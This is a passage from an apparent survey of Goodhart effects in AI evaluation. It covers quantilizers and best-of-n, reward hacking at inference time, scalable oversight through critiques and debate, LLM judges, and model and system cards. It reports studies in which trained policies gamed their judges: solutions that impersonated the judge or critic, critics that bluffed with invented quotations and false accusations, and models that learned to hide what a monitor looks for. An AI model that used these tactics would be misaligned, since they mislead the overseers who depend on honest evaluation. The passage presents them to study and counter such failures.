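| 50% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 5.00 | −2.33 |

The guarantee is best when q is about 10%. Lowering q from 10% to 1% adds less than one point to the score, but the possible error grows tenfold. These are worst cases, and a real proxy's errors probably don't all fall on the top-scoring options.

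Soft optimization is the general name for deliberately limiting how hard a system optimizes. The blog post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes setting this limit from a bound on the proxy's error that developers estimate with held-out data. Under the post's own measure of reliability, the best policy sometimes also excludes the highest-scoring options, because the proxy is too uncertain for them.

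A commenter on the post points out that almost any form of regularization, including the KL penalty, is optimal against some set of possible errors. Such optimality is therefore a weak reason to prefer quantilizers. It matters more whether real proxies have the kind of error that quantilizers assume, which is small on average but possibly enormous in rare cases.

### Rare disasters

Suppose the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million decisions. A quantilizer with q = 1% could raise that rate to at most once in 10,000, which may still be too often. Over 10,000 independent decisions at the higher rate, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%, compared with about 1% under the base distribution.

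A KL limit gives much weaker protection. This quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q) = log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Another policy with the same divergence could raise the probability of the disaster from one in a million to about 38%:

0.38 × log(0.38/0.000001) + 0.62 × log(0.62/0.999999) ≈ 4.6 nats.

A quantilizer's limit prevents this because it applies to each output separately.

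### Best-of-n sampling as an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling also limits expected harm, because an output can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 1%. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n as a simpler way to implement something almost as good as a quantilizer.

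With normally distributed scores, best-of-100 gains about 2.5 standard deviations on the proxy, compared with 2.67 for a quantilizer that samples from the top 1%. In about 37% of cases, none of the 100 samples is in the top 1%, so best-of-100 returns a lower-scoring output. But both methods make the most extreme outputs 100 times as likely as they were in the original distribution, so the quantilizer is no safer against those outputs.

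Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall as n increased, which is possible even if best-of-n is nearly a quantilizer, because the limit on harm grows with n. At n = 60,000, that limit guarantees almost nothing. Randomizing among the best options therefore still requires choosing q well.

### Reward hacking at inference time

Developers often use best-of-n at inference time, when a finished model answers questions. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) study overoptimization in this setting, which they call reward hacking. They prove that, under their assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. They describe hacking as inevitable, but the theorem also allows the true reward to keep rising for all n.

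For example, rank answers by proxy score from u = 0 (lowest) to u = 1 (highest), and suppose the true reward is u − 0.5u²⁰. The true reward then follows the proxy closely for most answers but falls near the top. The average true reward under best-of-n is

n/(n + 1) − 0.5 × n/(n + 20).

It is 0.48 with one sample, peaks at about 0.75 with eight, and falls to 0.57 with 100.

Because there is at most one peak, a developer can search for it. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the best setting using a set of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores. It can tune n directly or tune a method called Soft Best-of-n, which picks among the n samples at random with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and λ = 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. When λ is zero, every sample is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

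In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. From about n = 50, the tuned soft method had an average true reward 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In a second experiment, they trained reward models on noisy labels and used a gold model as the judge. Tuning reached the peak reward and avoided the decline that followed. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting ignored it. HedgeTune needs true scores for calibration. A gold model that is too slow for everyday use can supply them, but only if it is reliable.

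Randomizing was less effective for robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidates on models that control robots. No single setting was best at both completing tasks safely and avoiding safety violations for every kind of scoring error tested. The benefit was modest, according to the paper.

### Penalizing unusual answers

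Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies a chi-squared penalty by accepting or rejecting samples, without retraining the model. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that this penalty reweights the base distribution linearly. Above a cutoff, an answer's weight grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A KL penalty makes the weight grow exponentially with the score, while a quantilizer gives every answer above its cutoff the same weight. On GSM8K, InferenceTimePessimism's accuracy leveled off as the number of samples increased, while best-of-n's accuracy fell.

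Huang and colleagues also show that no method of selecting answers can make up for a weak base policy. They compare each method with a target policy and measure how far the target is from the base policy by C, the average of the ratio between their probabilities when answers come from the target. If e is the root-mean-square error of the reward model on ordinary answers, then for any method there are problems where it falls short of the target by at least

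¼ × e × √C.

If the target always gives answers from the best 1% of the base distribution, C is 100. With e = 0.1, the shortfall can then be at least 0.25 points. Getting better answers requires a more accurate reward model or a base policy that already produces good answers more often.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative because it also holds back good answers that are only slightly unusual. Their method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unfamiliar to the reward model, so they subtract the prediction error from the answer's score.

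On GSM8K, best-of-n with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. But ignoring the reward model and picking the answer with the smallest prediction error ended at 80.3%. On the other two benchmarks, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. Much of the improvement may therefore come from preferring typical answers rather than from using the reward model better.

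### When quantilization beats imitation

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than pure imitation or pure optimization. His answer depends on hidden value, the part of an action's true value that the proxy leaves out. He assumes that hidden losses in human demonstrations, net of hidden gains, average at most k.

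- If hidden gains have an upper limit but losses don't, a quantilizer has the best guarantee.
- If losses have a limit but gains don't, either imitation or optimization has the best guarantee.
- If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

The last case is difficult because large gains and losses can cancel out in the demonstrations. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and the other half −1,000, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 50% always does harm. Taylor recognized this problem too. The earlier guarantee rules out such cancellation by assuming that the average size of the errors is small.

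Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which maximizing the proxy led to the wrong behavior. He approximated each quantilizer by training a network to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

| Task | Proxy | What the maximizer did | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
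| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell | 3,835 |
| Play video pinball without a known trick | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

The quantilizers beat the maximizer on all three tasks. They did substantially better than a network that imitated all the demonstrations only on the hopping robot task, with q = 1%, and somewhat worse than that network on the other two.

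This was nearly the opposite of what the theory suggested, since only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only a sample of demonstrations and that the trained networks only approximated the intended distribution. Too little data may partly explain the result, since the top 1% is about 38 episodes for the hopping demonstrations but only about four for the pinball games.

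### Where the trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* objects that nobody has explained where a trusted base distribution comes from, or how to estimate its expected error. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* replies that the distribution could be a model of human behavior, or any set of policies whose results people can evaluate. A language model trained on human text is an obvious candidate, but that text also includes people's mistakes and bad behavior.

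A quantilizer can make these faults much more common. If people cheat on 1% of tasks and cheating scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% will cheat every time. Like the KL penalty, it therefore does little to prevent shortcuts that are already common.

The limit on probability also applies to good options. If the base distribution solves a difficult problem once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% solves it at most once in ten million. A designer can lower q to improve performance, but *Embedded Agency* warns that this may seem to work until the system suddenly fails. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* concedes that its approach would severely restrict a system's abilities until developers have a much better measure of human values, and that people would be tempted to bypass the restriction.

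A developer can build a quantilizer by sampling from the base distribution and keeping the best samples, but finding an option in the top millionth takes about a million samples. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one of the writers called training a quantilizer an open problem. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests an objective much like that of KL-regularized training, with a reward that is high above a cutoff and low below it. If the reward is 1 for the top 1% of outputs and 0 for the rest, and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty would take more than 99% of its outputs from that top 1%, but it is less certain that training would find this policy.

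### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee can fail badly when the harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two options that are equally likely under the base distribution. With q = 50%, it takes the higher-scoring option every time. No option becomes more than twice as likely, but the whole sequence goes from about one in a million to certain. If that sequence is a harmful computer program, limiting each step does not prevent the agent from writing it.

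If harm is additive across decisions, the total expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Designers can avoid this assumption by quantilizing complete plans, but then each step can improve only a little. Applying q = 1% to a plan with 20 independent steps allows about as much optimization as applying q = 79% to each step.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to agents that can move between situations, some of which have a false observed reward. The agent chooses at random among situations whose observed reward is above a threshold. If 100 situations have an observed reward of at least 0.9 and no more than five of those rewards are false, the average true reward is at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. An agent that seeks the highest observed reward may instead settle in a situation where that reward is false. The guarantee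 depends on high rewards being common, and the agent loses some reward while moving between situations.

An agent might also build another system or hand control to one. MIRI argues that a quantilizer could avoid delegating to a maximizer, because delegation would be a bizarre action under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* counters that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. Both can be right, since a quantilizer is fairly unlikely to take a rare action in a single decision but may take one over many decisions. Delegation also isn't bizarre if people often build optimizers to solve their problems.

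### Ties and lotteries on leaderboards

A commenter on Carey's blog post *When to use quantilization* (2019) compares quantilization to pass/fail grading. If teachers get a bonus when their students' test scores pass a threshold, good teachers can probably earn it without drilling test-taking skills, though weaker teachers may still resort to drilling. A respondent suggests that hiring at random from the teachers above the threshold would be a closer equivalent, but warns that quantilization's guarantee assumes a fixed amount of fake performance, while real teachers might all exploit the measure as far as they can.

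By analogy, benchmark organizers could treat all models above a threshold as tied, or a buyer could choose at random among the top ten. If one of those ten models had cheated its way to first place, the buyer's chance of picking it would fall from 100% to 10%. Declaring ties would also give developers less reason to chase small gains above the threshold, but a developer just below it would still have a strong reason to cheat.

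The models on a leaderboard are a poor base distribution because developers decide which models to enter. A company that enters ten variants of a model can fill all ten places in a random draw from the top ten, and if every leading developer trains on the test questions, choosing at random doesn't help. Treating models as tied is easier to justify when their scores differ by less than the margin of error. A buyer could then test the tied models on the buyer's own tasks instead of choosing at random.

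## Scalable oversight: helping a judge evaluate work it could not check alone

Quantilizers and KL penalties keep a policy near outputs that people already trust, but they are less suitable for work that people cannot easily check. For example, a reviewer with one hour to read a 5,000-line program will notice obvious bugs but may miss subtle ones. If developers train a model on that reviewer's approval, the model gains as much reward from making a bug harder to spot as from fixing it. Approval becomes a worse proxy as the work gets harder, even if the reviewer is careful and honest.

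Scalable oversight means helping a judge, either a person or a language model, evaluate work it could not check alone. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model's verdicts supply the reward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may naturally come to use each generation of models to judge the next, stronger one.

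Researchers can't measure success on questions that nobody can answer, so they choose questions with known answers and a judge who can't answer them reliably without help. In "sandwiching", for example, non-experts answer questions with a model's help, and researchers score them against experts' answers.

### Breaking a task into checkable parts

Someone who can't assess a whole proof may be able to assess each line. In task decomposition, a model splits a question into smaller ones, answers them and explains how the answers combine. The judge checks the pieces and asks the model to split any that are still too hard to check.

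Small errors add up under this method. If a judge is right about each part 99% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, all 50 verdicts on a 50-part task will be right only about 61% of the time. The split can also be faulty. Every function in a program may match its description while the program as a whole doesn't do what it should, so the judge also has to check how the parts fit together.

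Kenton and colleagues tried a simple version of decomposition while training a model on mathematics problems. They asked for solutions in short numbered steps, which a judge could evaluate one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and later fell faster. They suspect the format distracted from the mathematics. This is weak evidence against decomposition in general, because they changed only how the model presented its solutions.

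### Model-written critiques

A second model can point out flaws in an answer, giving the judge a critique to read alongside it. Checking a specific complaint is usually easier than searching for problems. For example, the judge can check a complaint that a function fails on an empty list by running the function on one.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticize, so more capable models don't automatically make oversight easier.

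Elasky and colleagues then tested when a critique helps a weaker judge. A model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, which requires working out an abstract rule from examples. In the baseline, called consultancy, the same model defended its solution without a reply. In the other condition, a critic stated whether it agreed with the solution and argued for that view. The judge saw the problem and the solution in both conditions.

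The judges' score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. If half the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 50% but a macro-F1 of only 33%. The table also shows, for a sample of the judges' correct verdicts, how often they worked through the solution themselves.

| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the solution: consultancy → with critic |
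|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in the three pairings where it was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, it was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarize the critique instead of checking it. Because these problems occurred together, five pairings can't show which one matters more. The first result also depends on the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt reduced the gain to 7.3 points.

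Where critiques helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting noticeably more correct ones. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the policy for its mistake. A single critique was enough, since letting both sides continue arguing left 94–99% of the verdicts unchanged.

### Debate and the case for honesty

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more adversarial method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems take turns arguing for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. Irving and his coauthors hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to refute, so training would favor honest arguments.

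For example, suppose a debater gives a false result for a calculation with 1,024 steps. Its opponent asks for the intermediate result after step 512. If that result is false, the first half contains an error, and if it is true, the error is in the second half. The opponent then asks for the result at the midpoint of the faulty half, and so on. After ten rounds only one step is left, which the judge could check without understanding the rest.

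*AI safety via debate* uses complexity theory to make a more general version of this argument. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Mathematicians believe this class is far larger than the set of problems the judge could settle alone. When the paper was published, the only experiment was a basic one with images of handwritten digits.

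The honest debater in the example has to know every intermediate result, which may be unrealistic. The original theory let the honest debater simulate exponentially many steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater can win using a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many.

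Evidence on whether honesty has an advantage in practice is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), language models were most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. This favors honesty only as far as those beliefs are true, since a model that is confidently wrong could be just as persuasive.

### Obfuscated arguments

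A dishonest debater can also make an argument with so many parts that nobody can find the false one. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says it is prime because it has no factor in the first range of candidates, none in the second, and so on. One of these claims is false. The honest debater knows from a fast test that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. A judge who doesn't understand the test sees the honest debater insist that the argument is wrong without being able to say where.

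In the obfuscated-arguments problem, a dishonest debater makes a long argument with a false step that the honest debater can't find. Questioning the dishonest debater doesn't help, because they may not know which step is false either. Dishonest debaters can win this way if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has found an error, but rejecting all such arguments would prevent honest debaters from using long ones.

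In a later paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and the same colleagues change the opponent's task. The prover still splits the argument into parts, but the opponent, now called the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true instead of trying to identify the false one. The prover then has to pick a part where this probability is wrong, and the debate continues there.

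Suppose an argument has 100 parts, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives every part a 99% probability. The prover has no information about any particular part that would show its estimate is too low or too high, so the estimates stand. Under those estimates, one false part is expected, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion.

The prover could try obfuscation again when the debate moves to a single part. In the simplified case the paper uses to explain its proof, this leaves the estimator's probability for each part off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts. With 100 parts, the error is at most 0.0001 for each part and 0.01 in total.

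Under this method, an honest prover can also fail to convince the judge, for example when a true conclusion depends on 100 separate claims that each look only 99% certain. Honest provers need arguments that hold up when the estimates are slightly off, and some true conclusions may have no such argument. The proof also applies only to players who find nearly optimal strategies, which reinforcement learning may not produce.

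### Whether debate improves verdicts

Early experiments with language used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer the questions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues hid the text from the judge and let debaters quote from it. Debates between stronger models then helped weaker judges, and choosing more persuasive arguments helped further. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these problems, and judges did not consistently do better with it than when they answered alone. Elasky and colleagues infer that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding the relevant passages.

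Consultancy can also be too easy to beat. Experimenters often told the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a researcher, describes an AI judge that believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. If that judge trusts true and false advice equally, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, no better than guessing. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They also trained the debaters against copies of themselves. According to the talk, debate was the only method tested in which stronger debaters significantly improved the judge's accuracy.

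Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who begin with a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair in three short turns. In their experiments with people, they collected 507 judgments, and about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

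Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but part of it could have come from guessing, since people who abandoned their initial view and picked one of the two options at random would have reached about 50%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

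Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than people did.

### Optimizing against the assisted judge

A judge that assesses ordinary answers well may still reward bad ones once a policy has learned what earns a high score. To detect this Goodhart effect, researchers have to optimize a policy against the judge and compare the judge's rewards with the ground truth.

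In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection to test whether critiques help a weaker model judge solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B estimated how likely each solution was to be correct. On ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench, picking the judge's top choice from a larger set of solutions raised the approval rate but lowered the share of correct solutions, which is a Goodhart effect. When the judge also saw a critique, approval was lower, accuracy was higher and the Goodhart effect disappeared.

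Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of typical ones made no measurable difference. Adding a rebuttal from the solver improved accuracy on LiveCodeBench and visual puzzles, but reduced it on formal proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, so they could have missed modest effects.

Kenton and colleagues ran the more demanding test in 2026, with reinforcement learning. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved competition-style mathematics problems and also acted as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong. A smaller, fixed Gemini model judged whether the final answer was correct. It voted eight times, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes in favor gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

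Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less correlated with the truth. The policy had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

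With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy reached 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with training on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small and comes from only seven runs. The stability is more useful, because a developer without the true answers would see the reward rising and could not tell when to stop training.

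Some of this stability may come from slower learning, which could delay reward hacking by itself. When Kenton and colleagues trained with a critic, they used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. They also don't fully understand why the judge stayed reliable.

The critic also learned to game the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Instructions to be honest and confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because attacking those solutions earned the critic more reward. By the end of training, it rarely confirmed one.

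Removing the judge's private reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words weakened it, and the critic began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Giving the solver a rebuttal had not helped with the stronger judge, but with the weaker one it brought accuracy almost back to the stronger judge's level. This fits the idea that weaker judges depend more on the debate, although the solver's rebuttals relied on capital letters and accusations as well as on mathematics.

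### How large a gap oversight can bridge

All these experiments fix the gap between judge and model. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ask how the chance of successful oversight changes as that gap grows. They treat oversight as a game and give each side an Elo score, the rating used in chess. If the overseer's score exceeds the other system's by d, the overseer wins with probability

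1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player's score in a particular game rises with its general ability only between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, the player is too weak to do the task at all, and on the upper one, more ability no longer helps. Engels and colleagues fitted such curves to a version of the game Nim and then to four oversight games: debate, a search for backdoors in code, wargames, and Mafia, in which players look for hidden enemies. Elasky and colleagues report that debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at a given gap in ability, but that this chance fell in every game as the other system got stronger.

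Overseeing a stronger system through several small steps may work better than doing so in one large step. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer a 400-point Elo advantage, and the final system is 400 points stronger than the first trusted model. Overseeing it directly succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. Two steps work best in this example, but oversight still fails 42% of the time.

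If the rules give the overseer no advantage, adding steps lowers the success rate, from 9% with direct oversight to 6% with two steps. Engels and colleagues derive when nesting works and how many steps are best. Their theory suggests that developers should look for forms of oversight that favor the weaker side, since adding steps can't replace that advantage.

### Language models as benchmark judges

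Benchmark organizers have a similar difficulty with essays, advice and other answers that they can't match against a key. Expert graders are expensive, so many organizers use a language model as the judge. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but that they also favored longer answers, answers in certain positions, and answers they had written themselves.

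If a judge agrees with people in 80% of comparisons, the effect on a model's win rate depends on which answers the judge's errors favor. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 45% of comparisons. If the errors are random, A wins 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 47% of the time, so B keeps a smaller lead. If A writes longer answers and every error favors the longer answer, A wins 45% + 20% = 65% of the time.

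Organizers can control for position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates. Bias toward length and style is harder to remove because a longer answer is sometimes better. It also matters more when developers train on the judge's verdicts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* explains that optimization favors padding and polished formatting because they take less effort to produce than better reasoning. When Kenton and colleagues asked the judge to choose between two solutions, a common format in benchmarks, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

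Panels of judges are another possible remedy. Among the human panels that Carro and colleagues tested, those using weighted voting were the most accurate. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No panel significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with more members. Discussion can also strengthen an error that similar judges share. When similar judges discussed their verdicts, a lone judge with the right answer gave in more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer was corrected. The reverse was true in diverse panels.

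Critiques can also reveal mistakes in the benchmark itself. While running debates on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Elasky and colleagues found problems whose hidden tests did not match the written instructions, and they built a corrected version.

### What an assisted judge can and cannot repair

More accurate verdicts directly reduce regressional error, because the judge's mistakes then account for less of a high reward. A critic reduces this error when it helps the judge reject wrong solutions that happened to look right.

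Assistance also addresses extremal Goodhart by extending the range of answers the judge can assess. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the judge remained reliable further into training with a critic than without one. The critic may have helped by responding to the policy's current solutions, though the slower learning may also have contributed.

Debate is also one of the few remedies aimed at a policy that actively games its judge, because it rewards a critic for exposing the policy's tricks. But the critic can also earn reward by misleading the judge. In a related experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. More generally, training a model against a monitor can teach the model to hide what the monitor is meant to detect.

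Oversight does not decide what the judge should value. Everyone agrees on what counts as a correct answer in mathematics, but a judge of medical advice might care only about a reassuring tone. A good critic would then help that judge identify reassuring answers more accurately. Correcting this construct invalidity means reconsidering the goal, perhaps with the patients concerned. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to separate sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when no answer is objectively right, and their experiment does not cover such tasks.

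Even with objective answers, these methods fail if models learn to persuade judges faster than judges learn to evaluate their arguments. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the right verdict, using the true answers to set the reward without showing them to the critic. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for that alone. Persuasive tricks may be easier to learn than mathematical skills because one trick can work on every question, while each skill helps with only some. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, the policy without a critic learned to exploit the judge sooner and was less accurate on new problems.

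## Documentation: model cards, datasheets and system cards

Kenton and colleagues could tell that their policy was fooling its judge because they knew the true answers. People who read a published score usually can't check it that way, so they have to use whatever the developer discloses to judge whether the score is fair and applies to their own situation.

Documentation of a model's training data can show readers that the data overlaps with a benchmark. Readers can then disregard the model's score on that benchmark, and a developer who expects them to know about the overlap has less to gain from the score. Documentation doesn't directly change the proxy or the pressure to raise it, so a model that has memorized the benchmark still scores just as well.

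### What each document records

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), borrowing the idea from electronics, where manufacturers describe a component's characteristics and recommended uses. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses suit it. A good datasheet for the hospital data that Jacobs and Wallach discuss would have stated that the records showed patients' costs, not their needs.

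Model cards document trained models. Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, wanted people to be able to compare models on inclusiveness and fairness as well as on the usual metrics. A card is a page or two long and complements a datasheet (*A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models*, 2021). The card's nine sections cover basic details of the model, its intended use, factors that may affect its performance (such as demographic group), the metrics, the test data, the training data, quantitative analyses, ethical issues, and caveats or advice.

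Of a model card's nine sections, intended use and quantitative analyses matter most here. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the section on intended use also names out-of-scope uses that are easy to confuse with the intended ones. The quantitative analyses break results down by group and by combinations of groups. One of the original example cards was for a model that detects smiles. If such a model were right on 97% of photos of one group, which made up 90% of the test, and on 77% of photos of everyone else, its overall accuracy would be 95%, and only the breakdown would show the gap.

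AI laboratories now publish system cards with their most advanced models. System cards are much longer than model cards. They cover the model and its safeguards, and they report tests for dangerous abilities and misbehavior.

### How disclosure helps a reader

If a developer picks the best of ten equally good variants on a 1,000-question test, the published score will be about 2.2 points too high on average, as in the earlier example. If the model card reports the ten variants and the standard error, readers can estimate this regressional error and subtract it, though the published score itself is still too high.

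A fixed list of tests also makes selective reporting harder. Suppose two equally good models take 20 independent tests, and each leads on ten. A developer who reports only the ten wins makes its model look better at everything. If the developer had to name ten tests in advance, its model would lead on all ten only about one time in a thousand. On a standard form listing all 20 tests, readers would see that ten results were missing.

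Documentation helps with extremal Goodhart by stating the range of conditions in which someone checked the score. If the manufacturer of Manheim and Garrabrant's wind gauge prints its design limit on the case, the owner knows when to stop trusting the gauge, even though it is no more accurate above that limit.

### Reading a system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The two models have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic notes which model it used for each test, and by default it tested the final version. Without that note, a reader might credit Fable with a score that its safeguards would prevent. Comparisons with other companies' models are less reliable because Anthropic generally took those figures from the companies'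 own results or from public leaderboards, and the test settings may differ.

Six days after publishing its May 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected the description of one evaluation from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". A model with no limit can try more approaches before it answers, so the original wording would have misled readers who compared its score with that of a model on a fixed budget.

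Readers can also look for contamination. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 and reports results on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which took place in July, so the problems are unlikely to have been in the training data if the stated cutoff is right. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic corrected its account of training on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. The training data had included public test items, although the reported scores came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on. The September card also has an appendix with the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. Without a blocklist, a model that can search the web might look up the answers.

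In the September card, Anthropic acknowledges at least one weak test. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and its targets were simulated, not human. Both are good reasons for doubt, but they also allow the company to set aside a worrying score. Because the card includes both the score and the reasons, readers can disagree with Anthropic's conclusion.

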